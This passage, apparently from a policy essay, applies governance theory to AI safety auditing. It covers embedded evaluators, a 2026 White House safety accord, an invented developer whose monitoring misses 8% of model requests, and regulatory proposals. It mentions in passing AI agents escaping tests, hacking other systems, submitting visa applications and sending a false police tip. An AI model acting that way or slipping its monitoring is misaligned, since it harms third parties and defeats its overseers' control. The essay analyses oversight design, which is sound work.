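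In the numerical example, suppose that surprises add 1 more to the hybrid's cost than to the other two. The hybrid then costs 4 + 2k relative to the others and is cheapest only between k = 1.5 and k = 3. If surprises add 2 more, the hybrid only ties with the others, at k = 2. If they add more than 2, the hybrid is never cheapest, and a company whose needs become more specialised moves straight from market to hierarchy.

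In the blog post *“Disturbances” in Transaction Cost Economics* (2007), the management scholar Nicolai Foss called Williamson's discussion sketchy and asked why the frequency of disturbances should matter. He argued that parties can plan for disturbances they anticipate, however often they occur, so what should matter is how many they fail to foresee. Foss added that hardly anyone had tested whether disturbances make hybrids less stable.

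The forms companies choose also do not always match the theory's predictions. *Beyond generics*, a doctoral thesis from Erasmus University, describes a growing number of cases in which companies chose hybrids despite highly specialised investment and considerable uncertainty, conditions under which the standard theory predicts a hierarchy. Ménard even lists uncertainty among the main reasons for forming a hybrid, because partners who share resources can absorb a shock that would hurt either of them alone.

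These views are compatible if a hybrid is judged by how much it can do without new consent. At OpenAI, METR can investigate an unexpected finding anywhere in its assigned training run, whereas Apollo would need a new agreement to look beyond the models and periods in its contract.

### What lasting hybrids have in common

Franchises, airline alliances and research ventures look very different, and Ménard tried to identify what they share. He began with two companies. Each has core assets, A for one and B for the other, that it wants to keep to itself. Each also has a smaller asset, a or b, that is much more valuable when the companies use the two together. If they simply trade, nobody has authority over the joint use of a and b. If they merge, a single board controls everything, including A and B. In a hybrid, they pool a and b and some of the decisions about them, but stay separate in everything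 else and may even remain competitors.

Embedded evaluation fits this description. The developer contributes access to an unreleased model, and the evaluator contributes skill at finding certain failures and a reputation that outsiders trust. A credible outside finding requires both contributions. The developer keeps control of its products, and the evaluator keeps its other projects and its right to criticise.

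Ménard drew on a large body of empirical work to identify three conditions for a lasting hybrid. The partners must be committed before they invest, which they achieve by choosing each other carefully and agreeing on clauses that discourage opportunism. Each needs a secure claim to its share of the joint gains, such as a franchise royalty based on sales. Because neither can give the other orders, they also need a way to enforce the agreement, such as a joint committee or a private court.

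The evaluators' agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI meet these conditions unevenly. Both developers chose mostly organisations with established reputations, which helps with commitment. The gains are harder to secure, because METR takes no fee and much of what it gains is the freedom to publish what it learns, which every redaction reduces. Enforcement looks weakest. METR can publicly question a redaction at Anthropic, but the reported terms do not mention anyone who could settle the dispute. Williamson expected the contract behind a hybrid to provide for arbitration.

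Ménard's classification of hybrids contains a possible solution. In some hybrids, the partners do little more than share information, while the tightest, such as joint research ventures, create a centre with formal authority over the pooled assets. In hybrids between these extremes, partners often turn to an independent third party, like the organisations that certify the origin and quality of European food. A developer and an evaluator could similarly agree on a person to read a disputed passage and decide whether it needs to stay secret.

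### Which features can mix

Williamson described hybrids as intermediate in every respect, with medium-strength incentives, medium administrative control and a moderate ability to adapt. Makadok and Coff (2009), in *Both Market and Hierarchy*, rejected the idea that governance forms fall along a single line from market to hierarchy. They focused on hybrids that resemble a market in some ways and a hierarchy in others.

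One theory of hybrid governance focuses on incentives, ownership and formal authority. If a company can set each of these either as a market would or as a hierarchy would, there are eight combinations. Two are pure market and pure hierarchy, and the other six are hybrids, such as a sales agent who owns his car and works on commission but has to visit the customers his manager picks.

In their model, a company wants its workers to help one another because each worker's effort makes the others more productive. It cannot pay for cooperation directly, so it encourages it by adjusting the levers. For example, a large bonus for personal sales discourages a worker from spending an afternoon helping a colleague. The company might reduce the bonus, or keep it and give a manager authority to require the help. The best combination depends on the tasks and need not be moderate on any lever.

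The distinction separates two arrangements at Anthropic that both look like hybrids. METR and Faculty, the Accenture company, are both involved in arrangements that have outsiders working inside the developer, but METR takes no fee and Faculty will. For independence, this difference in incentives matters more than the similar access.

Other scholars share the doubt about fixed packages. *What Are Hybrid Forms and How Can They Be Modeled?* (2007), a blog post on Makadok and Coff, cites the organisation scholar Anna Grandori, who has long argued that companies can combine mechanisms in far more ways than Williamson allowed. Ebers (2016) found three types of hybrid in the German construction industry, only one of which was intermediate in the way Williamson described. Transaction costs alone could not adequately explain why companies chose one type over another. Williamson's curves are therefore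 more useful for deciding whether to consider a hybrid than for designing one.

Jean-François Hennart's *Explaining the Swollen Middle* offers a reason why mixed arrangements are so common. Paying people for results tempts them to cheat on anything the results do not measure, while directing their behaviour gives them less reason to work hard. Each problem becomes more expensive as a company relies more on the method that causes it, so using some of both often costs least. A safety tester paid for every flaw might report many trivial ones, and a tester on a fixed salary might stop looking too soon. A developer could reasonably employ salaried testers and also offer outsiders rewards for serious flaws.

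### Price, authority and trust side by side

Williamson's curves imply that a company should choose one form for a given transaction. At k = 3 in the example, it would use a hybrid every time. Yet companies often make some units of a part themselves and buy the rest, which would be wasteful if one form were better. Williamson mentioned the practice in a footnote, suggesting that each method can discipline the other, but saw this as a refinement of his theory.

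Bradach and Eccles (1989), in *Price, Authority, and Trust*, treated mixed governance as central. They named price, authority and trust as the mechanisms that control transactions, which correspond roughly to contract, hierarchy and network. They argued that the three are independent, so more of one need not mean less of another. For example, a large manufacturer's divisions may charge each other for parts while head office can overrule the price. The Massachusetts homebuilders Eccles studied relied on both fixed prices and trust in the same relationship.

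Bradach and Eccles also gave the plural form its name. They argued that to understand such organisations, researchers have to look beyond individual transactions to the whole structure of controls. A contract that seems too weak on its own may be adequate if the company has another source of information about the same work. Apollo's four-month assignment at OpenAI should therefore be judged together with the company's own monitoring and the other three assessors' work, including whether any of these covers what Apollo cannot see.

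### How owned and franchised restaurants improve each other

Jeffrey Bradach's *Using the Plural Form in the Management of Restaurant Chains* (1997) studies five large American chains that owned some outlets and franchised others. It examines how they handled four tasks: opening new outlets, keeping standards uniform, responding to local conditions, and changing the whole chain when necessary.

Restaurant chains are good subjects because their company-owned and franchised outlets sell the same food under the same name, but head office governs them differently. The manager of a company-owned outlet earns mostly a salary and answers to a supervisor who watches the outlet's performance. The chain monitors franchisees less closely and often has to persuade them to do what it could order a manager to do.

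Bradach found that company-owned and franchised outlets made up for each other's weaknesses. Having both helped a chain grow faster, since it could open outlets with its own staff and through franchisees at the same time. Head office could also compare results, so each group had a standard to match or beat. Franchisees tried out ideas suited to their own areas, and the company tested promising ones in its own outlets, where it could order a trial and collect figures that helped persuade other franchisees. Some company managers also became franchisees and took methods with them.

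The study covers only five chains, all large, established and successful, so it is better evidence of how the mix works than of how much it helps.

In AI safety, the comparison between groups is the most useful of these effects. When a METR employee found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, the company learned how its testers' work compared with that of a capable outsider. Without such a result, an in-house team can compare itself only with its own past performance. The movement of people is more awkward, because a manager who becomes a franchisee helps keep the restaurants uniform, but a researcher who moves from an evaluator to a developer raises the conflict of interest that Bak-Coleman criticised.

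According to *The Plural Form in Franchising*, franchisees supply initiative, but a chain also needs enough outlets of its own to have the right incentives to evaluate their innovations. This is probably because a chain that earns only a share of franchisees' sales will favour anything that raises sales, even if it costs the restaurants more than it brings in. A chain with its own restaurants pays some of those costs.

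In the same way, in-house testing makes a developer a better judge of outside testing. A company whose own staff have tried to measure deception in a model will know which methods are fragile and how long a serious test takes. It can notice when an evaluator's result depends on a faulty setup, and it has less excuse for dismissing a sound result. A developer that bought all its testing would find it harder to judge whether an evaluator had been careful.

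Kranz and Lewin-Solomons (2008), in *Decision Structures in Franchise Systems of the Plural Form*, offered a different explanation. Franchisees in American fast food usually have strong contractual obligations to carry out the chain's decisions, so the chain could exploit them by imposing expensive promotions that increase its royalties at their expense. Owning stores makes this less attractive to the chain, so it works as a commitment not to do it. A developer could make a similar commitment by holding its internal audit team to the same redaction rules as outside evaluators, because its own board would then notice if the rules made reports useless.

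The two explanations are hard to separate because both predict that chains will keep some stores of their own, as most do. Francine Lafontaine and Kathryn Shaw followed franchise chains over many years and found that the company-owned share usually settled at a fairly steady level after an early period of adjustment, averaging about 15% among established chains. At least in franchising, this is evidence against the view that plural forms are only a step toward a single form.

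Comparing two groups fairly is difficult, however. *The Rational of Plural Forms*, by Chabaud, Lavit d'Hautefort and Saussier, examined 150 outlets of a French chain. Company outlets at first appeared to do better in both finances and quality. Once the study controlled for each outlet's characteristics, franchised outlets did better, although company outlets responded faster to changes that head office imposed. A developer could be misled in the same way by comparing an in-house team that had worked with a model for months to outsiders who had a week. It should give the two teams similar time and access, or adjust for the difference.

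### Making and buying at once

Carmakers, metalworking firms and clothing companies often make a component themselves and also buy it from suppliers. In *Plural Governance in Industrial Purchasing* (2003), Jan Heide treats this practice partly as a response to missing information. A buyer often cannot tell whether a supplier is skilled, or whether a late or faulty delivery was the supplier's fault. If the buyer also makes the component, it knows more about what the work costs and what can go wrong.

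In *Concurrent sourcing, governance mechanisms, and performance outcomes in industrial value chains*, Heide, Wathne and Kumar (2013) reported two studies of the clothing industry. They found that the results of manufacturers' safeguards with outside suppliers depended both on the safeguard and on whether the manufacturer also produced in-house. A contract clause that works well for a company with its own production may therefore work differently for a company without it. A small AI developer that copied Anthropic's agreement with METR, but had no risk team to work with the visitors, might get much less from it.

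In *Reconceptualizing plural sourcing*, Krzeminska, Hoetker and Mellewigt described earlier findings on making and buying as rich but inconsistent. They attributed part of the confusion to researchers treating different combinations as one category. Making and buying, making and forming an alliance, and buying and forming an alliance each have their own strengths and limits. A developer that has an internal audit team and hires a firm for a short test is making and buying. If it instead embeds outside evaluators for a year, it is making and forming an alliance, so studies of ordinary suppliers are a weaker guide.

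In their 2010 working paper, the three also asked when inside and outside inputs count as the same, and proposed treating similarity as a matter of degree. The degree of similarity affects how much a developer can learn about one test from another. If the in-house team and an outside evaluator both measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks, a gap between their scores needs an explanation. If one measures cyberattacks and the other deception, the developer has covered more ground but has no benchmark for either team. Overlap costs more, but a company that gives each tester different topics loses much of the benefit of having several.

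No single amount of overlap is therefore right in every case. According to *How Much to Make and How Much to Buy*, the best mix depends on how much each source makes the other more useful and on the limits within each, such as a shortage of capacity. The paper also warns that studies of individual make-or-buy decisions can give biased estimates if they ignore the benefits of combining making and buying. This calls for some caution about the hundreds of tests that Williamson cited in support of his theory, since many of them examined one decision at a time.

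### The cost of combining conflicting modes

A company that partly uses both market and hierarchy can get some of the benefits of each, but the two may also interfere with each other. *Semi-externalization, semi-internalization, misalignment costs, and CEOs' assessments of venture capitalists' support* calls the resulting loss a misalignment cost and subtracts it from the hybrid's benefits. A hybrid is worth choosing when the remaining benefits exceed what the company would gain from either a pure market after transaction costs or a pure hierarchy after administrative costs.

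Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hybrid brings benefits of 5 from its market side and 5 from its hierarchical side, while either pure form brings 10 but costs 3 to run. If the misalignment cost is 2, the hybrid is worth 8 and each pure form is worth 7. If the misalignment cost rises to 4, the hybrid is worth 6, less than either pure form.

Embedded evaluators benefit most from employee-like access when staff speak to them as colleagues. But the evaluators' job is to tell outsiders what they find, and an engineer who expects a remark to appear in a public report will say less. OpenAI's attestation rule may make staff readier to talk, but it limits what Apollo can publish. A more permissive rule would let Apollo publish more but may make staff less willing to talk. Careful drafting of the rule can reduce these losses, though probably not eliminate them.

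A plural form avoids some of this friction by keeping the mechanisms in separate relationships, but it has drawbacks. Mols, in *Plural Governance and Performance*, weighed the gains from making and buying the same thing against the expense of running two structures and the conflicts between the units. An in-house safety team may see an outside evaluator as a rival for influence, or worry that a critical report will reflect badly on its work. Because the team often holds the data the evaluator needs, the developer's managers have to make cooperation part of the team's job.

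When a client buys several kinds of things from the same vendor, the mechanisms governing one area can also conflict with those governing another (Agndal, Arvidsson and Nilsson, 2023). Anthropic's wider business with Accenture creates a conflict of this type, because a harsh report from Faculty could damage that business. Separate contracts for the two kinds of work would help only if the people managing the commercial relationship had no say over the evaluation.

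## The 2026 White House accord as a mix, and how a safety finding moves through it

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits six companies to combining command, contract and network mechanisms. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Later statements list SpaceX in place of xAI because SpaceX owns xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several other executives attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

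### The text and its dates

The accord is one page long, with a second page for signatures. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of what follows, which is a list of four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The named areas are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways".
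2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the people who run the controls and the internal and external auditors, and receives their reports. It also makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

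The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the wording about hacking to the test incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The accord introduces its four layers with the phrase "we believe each company should implement". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose security conditions on foreign investors, objects that nobody can show a company has broken a "should". The word "will" appears only in the promise to meet. The negotiator's reading is slightly too harsh, because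 the accord ends by stating that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. But a company could honour that commitment in many ways, some of them very weak.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and the White House published a set of dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five dated commitments, which appear below with the mechanism that each part of the accord relies on.

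| Part of the accord | Mechanism | Commitment and date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Hierarchy | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Hierarchy | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Contract | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Hierarchy | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |
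| Meetings between companies | Network | No date |

The deadline for hiring an auditor falls, awkwardly, a month before the deadline for settling the minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess. The board's commitment is also the weakest, since CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet.

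### Where the mechanisms meet

Three of the five parts are hierarchy. The board committee is one of them because its members, though independent of management, are directors at the top of the company's chain of command. The auditor's role depends on a contract, which becomes a hybrid if the auditor's staff work inside the company. The meetings are a network because no company can give another orders.

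The accord creates a plural form by giving the internal team and the outside auditor almost the same task, in almost the same words. The auditor only assesses, but the internal team must also make sure that problems get fixed.

The accord is much less clear about how the parts connect. The company picks its own auditor, since it need only "partner with" one. Management could choose without consulting the committee, and the government has no say. The accord does not define independence or set qualifications for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, a question the accord leaves open. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer.

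The strongest connection in the accord is between the outsider who reports the findings and the board committee that hears them, because the committee's members do not run the company day to day. Nobody else has a right to see the report. The accord does not name anyone who can order a stop, and refers only to fixing problems. The companies promised to meet about standards, but this does not oblige any of them to disclose its own failures to rivals.

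### A finding at an invented developer

Suppose a developer called Calder has signed the accord and hired an auditor called Finch. Most of Calder's staff use an unreleased model through a coding assistant, where a monitoring system checks everything the model does. A few engineers also run overnight data jobs through an older tool. It connects directly to the model, and nobody ever linked it to the monitoring system.

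In March 2027 Finch compares two sets of records. The servers that run the model handled 5 million requests from staff in February, but the monitoring system logged only 4.6 million. The other 400,000, or 8%, went unchecked.

**Does the accord cover the gap?** Under the accord, the controls should monitor models "during training and deployment", but the accord does not define deployment. OpenAI treats use by its own staff as a stage of deployment. If Calder uses the term only for releases to customers, its managers can argue that the accord does not cover the overnight jobs, and the finding could stall before anyone discusses how serious it is. Testing is also neither clearly training nor clearly deployment, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

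Calder's internal team missed the problem because it tested only how the monitoring system handled the requests it received. The team had to make sure that monitoring was working as intended, so every week it fed the system examples of bad behaviour, and the system caught them. The accord does not require anyone to check whether the system receives all the requests, and the company decides what its controls are intended to do. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that companies are free to set the scope and scale of their own oversight. At Calder this freedom does harm even though the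 team sincerely believes that it has done its job.

Finch, the auditor, found the problem by having access to the server records. The accord calls for an independent assessment but lets the contract determine what the auditor can see. If Calder had agreed to show Finch only the monitoring system, Finch would probably have repeated the internal team's tests and reached the same reassuring result. A second check helps much less if it is limited to the same systems as the first. Real contracts contain limits of this kind, such as the agreed models and periods in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.

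Finch shows Calder a draft, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI after the Hugging Face investigation. Calder's managers reply that the overnight jobs only sort data, and they ask Finch to call the gap minor. The accord has no severity scale, no deadline for a reply and no one to settle the dispute. Finch also hopes Calder will renew its contract. It might hold its ground or accept a milder sentence to finish the report. Either way, the unchecked requests continue while the two sides exchange drafts.

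**When does the board hear?** The committee is supposed to receive reports from the external auditor, so Calder's managers would break the accord if they kept the finding from the directors. But the accord does not say that directors must get the auditor's own text, so managers might summarise the finding or include it in a long list of small problems. The accord also leaves the timing open. If the committee meets every three months and the report arrives a week after a meeting, staff will send more than a million further unchecked requests before the directors discuss it.

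**Who can stop the jobs?** The directors have to make sure that Calder fixes the problem. Calder could do so by switching the old tool off the same evening, which would interrupt research, or by connecting it to the monitoring over the next six weeks while leaving it running. Whether the committee can insist on the first option depends on the powers that Calder's board has given it. A power to delay releases, like the one OpenAI's committee has, would not help because Calder is not releasing anything. The chief executive could order the shutdown at once, but the accord contains no rule on when to do so.

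Closing the gap also does not show what the model did while it was unmonitored. To find out, somebody would have to search the old jobs, if the tool kept records of them. The accord calls for a remedy to "any issues identified", but nobody has yet identified an issue in those jobs. If a search showed that the model had entered another organisation's server, the accord would not require Calder to tell that organisation.

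Some invented probabilities show how much depends on these hand-offs. If the internal team and the auditor each have an independent 50% chance of noticing such a gap, at least one notices it 75% of the time. The finding must then get past the managers, the committee and the engineers who make the repair. If each of these steps succeeds 90% of the time, Calder closes the gap in about 55% of cases (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A second auditor as good as the first would raise this to about 64%. Sending the auditor's report straight to the committee would remove one step and raise it to about 61%, and would require only a clause in the contract.

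Other developers could use Calder's lesson, which is to compare the server records with the monitoring logs. The regular meetings would be a natural place to share it, and it could become one of the best practices the companies promised to write. But Calder's lawyers might prefer that it not share the lesson. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A technical tip about monitoring carries little of that risk, so embarrassment is probably the larger obstacle. Finch may know of other clients with the same flaw, but its confidentiality terms would normally prevent it from naming Calder. Microsoft did not sign the accord, so it might not hear the lesson unless another body, such as the Frontier Model Forum or the planned Standards Authority, passed it on.

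The accord has no provision for reporting the finding to a public body, though the task force can still react to events that come to its attention. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first "action" followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. In that case, a model had already reached a government system. Calder's gap has not yet hurt anyone, so it is the kind of problem that an audit is best placed to catch and the government is least likely to hear about.

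### What the accord omits

The accord's most obvious omission is a sanction. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. If Calder left the old tool running for a year, it would face no penalty under the accord, and its reputation might not suffer either, because no one has to publish the audit.

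Calder would still face other pressures. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its main competitors did. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and that the task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to them. These pressures mostly apply after someone has suffered harm or a company has misled the public, so they would give Calder a reason to avoid a disaster but only a weak reason to fix a gap that outsiders do not know about.

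The accord also lacks a common audit standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord sets no single testing method and provides for no government-appointed auditor. One auditor could check whether a monitoring system raises the right alerts, and another whether it covers every use of the model. Both could then report that the controls worked as intended, and a customer comparing two developers would not know that the reports meant different things. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed would show the difference, but the accord does not use them or any other scale. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says the accord also leaves open independence rules and public disclosure of results, and that both matter to whether anyone will believe the audits.

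A problem with financial controls at Nvidia, one of the signatories, shows what disclosure can add. On December 4 the company said its internal controls over financial reporting were ineffective because senior managers had not reported relationships as its conflict-of-interest policy required. It also said investors should no longer rely on its auditor PwC's report on those controls, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia delays quarterly filing, admits management failings*. Nvidia said the weaknesses had not caused errors in its published results. An audit under established standards still gave more assurance than it should have, but investors learned this from a filing with the securities regulator. The accord would not require a developer to tell the public if its safety auditor withdrew a favourable report.

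Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favorable, calling the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation. This fairly describes the accord's structure, which calls for some signatories to do more than they did before. The meetings between companies could also fill in the missing standard. But the accord sets no date for that work, and Stan notes that it sets none for the audits themselves. A company that hired an auditor on December 31, 2026, and received its first report in 2029 would have met the published deadline.

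## The case that private arrangements need public authority behind them

A company that ignores the White House accord faces no penalty under it, and an auditor that finds a serious danger has no public body to tell. Many critics conclude that private safety arrangements will fail without government backing. Their main argument concerns externalities, the costs that fall on people who have no part in a decision or contract. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, and neither better management at OpenAI nor a stricter contract with an evaluator would have given Hugging Face a say.

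Some of these critics would keep private checkers and have the government license and supervise them. Others want binding public rules for developers first, with private bodies helping to apply them.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two failings of current regulation. The first is a technical deficit, in which legislators and agencies struggle to turn a goal such as safety into technical requirements quickly enough. Governments have therefore relied on industry bodies to write the standards, which creates the second failing, a democratic deficit. A technical standard also settles how much risk the public will bear in return for faster innovation, and nobody elected the people who write it.

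Their scheme would work in five steps:

1. The government sets a required outcome. It can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private companies that want to act as regulators apply for a licence and show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires the companies it wants to regulate to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
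4. The regulator sets requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. A regulator of banks might build software that samples their transactions automatically.
5. The government audits the regulators against the outcome.

The regulated companies pay their regulators. Competition for their business should lead regulators to develop cheaper and better methods, but it could also make them lenient, since many companies would prefer a regulator that asks little. Hadfield and Clark rely on licences and government audits to prevent this. A regulator whose clients miss the required outcome could lose its licence, even if it was popular with them.

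This safeguard works best where failures are common enough to count. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that each company under a careful regulator has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and each company under a lax regulator has a 3% chance. If each regulator supervises five companies for five years, the careful one has a 78% chance of seeing no catastrophes and the lax one has a 47% chance. The government would therefore have to judge them by something else, such as how often their companies' monitoring catches misbehaviour that testers plant. Regulators could then learn to do well on that measure without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

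Clark works at Anthropic, which would be among the regulated companies, so he has an interest in the design. A regulatory market would still give outside checkers a stronger position than they have now. METR and Redwood feared that a harsh report on the Hugging Face incident would deter developers from inviting outsiders in. Under Clark's scheme, a developer could switch regulators but would still be required to have one.

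### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that opts in must show one of them that it meets a heightened standard of care, meaning that it takes more precautions than the law would otherwise expect. In return, it is protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner could sue the criminal but not the developer.

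Developers would presumably pay for certification, since Ball expects the certifying bodies to compete on cost as well as on standards and methods of checking. Whether developers join depends on how much they fear being sued. Suppose a developer sees a 1% chance each year of losing a $2 billion case over misuse. Protection is worth about $20 million a year, so the developer would pay $15 million a year for certification. If court rulings cut the chance to 0.5%, protection is worth only $10 million a year and the developer would not join.

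Ball's design also has to stop developers from choosing the laxest certifier. The government controls certifiers by authorising them. A body that certified careless developers could lose its authorisation, and its certificates would then protect nobody. Developers would therefore have their own reason to avoid a certifier with a poor reputation, provided they expected the government to notice the problem.

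The reward covers misuse by customers, but the worst incidents of 2026 involved developers' own models during testing. A certifier could still examine that testing, because Ball wants governance to apply to the whole company, including models it uses only internally. He argues that rules tied to individual models become outdated quickly. Developers update models almost weekly, and many thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared failed to cover them.

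Under the scheme, victims would also lose the right to sue the defendant most able to pay. In effect, Ball proposes that the public give up some compensation after an accident in exchange for more care beforehand. This is a good trade only if the certifiers' standards are demanding.

Ball suggests that the bodies he proposes could also pass safety research between companies that would risk antitrust trouble by exchanging it directly. Certification would then support networks as well as contracts.

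### Public rules first

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would give the government more of the decisions. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes the plan she published in October 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write safety standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm. Government testers and independent experts would test those systems continuously, and auditors would verify that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a model. Private auditors would still have a role, but companies would lose the power they have under the accord to define what their controls are supposed to achieve.

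Critics of industry self-policing, such as Karpf and Wheeler, support this order because a private standard reflects the interests of those who pay for it. Others want government to have powers that no private body can hold. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting and authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The heads of two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also separately repeated their calls for tighter guardrails on November 30 (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

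Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, adds that government has to know what exists before it can regulate. She and two colleagues proposed a national registry in 2023. Developers would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and data they had used to train their most advanced models, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a recruit is allowed to work. The government could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration.

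Because that off-switch works through buyers, it would do little about a model that only the developer uses. The disclosures would help more, since officials could learn from them about a danger at one company that other companies had not yet tested for.

Hadfield supports both the registry and regulatory markets, so public rules and licensed private bodies can coexist. The main dispute is over who decides how much caution is enough. Cantwell gives that decision to a public agency. Hadfield and Clark would have government set the outcome and leave the method to private regulators, while Ball would let certifiers compete with different standards.

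### State laws and the European code

American states have so far regulated mostly by making developers' internal rules enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. A developer can still rewrite its framework, but it risks a fine if it ignores the published version. The law therefore strengthens internal hierarchy and gives researchers a way to raise concerns outside management.

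New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Such deadlines help only once a company knows that something has happened. Most of Anthropic's delay over the false tip to the Philadelphia police came before it noticed the tip. The tip was also probably too minor to count as a reportable incident.

Illinois has gone further toward contractual governance. SB 315, which its legislature passed in the spring of 2026, requires annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors will then have clients that need an audit every year, which gives them more security than Apollo's four-month agreement with OpenAI.

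The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. The code strengthens internal control by requiring signatories to have a safety framework and assess risks. It also strengthens contracts, because signatories generally have to bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models. They are exempt if they can show that a model is as safe as an earlier one, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

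Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open proceedings under these rules against both companies over the summer's incidents, either that month or in January. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026), Article 55 of the act requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks, document their tests and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

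The act also exempts some research before a product reaches the market, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the act covers the incidents. The Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the European rules will offer little protection at the stage when both companies had their worst accidents.

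### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bring licensed private auditors into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sorts developers into tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one before:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main added duties |
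|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

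An independent verification organisation is a private body that judges whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough. It could see unredacted records at any time. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee these organisations, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the organisations were independent of the industry. The developer would choose the organisation and presumably pay it, so the licence and the annual report are the main safeguards against developers seeking out a lenient one.

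An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day. This would address the biggest weakness of contractual auditing, which is that auditors have no power to stop a danger they find.

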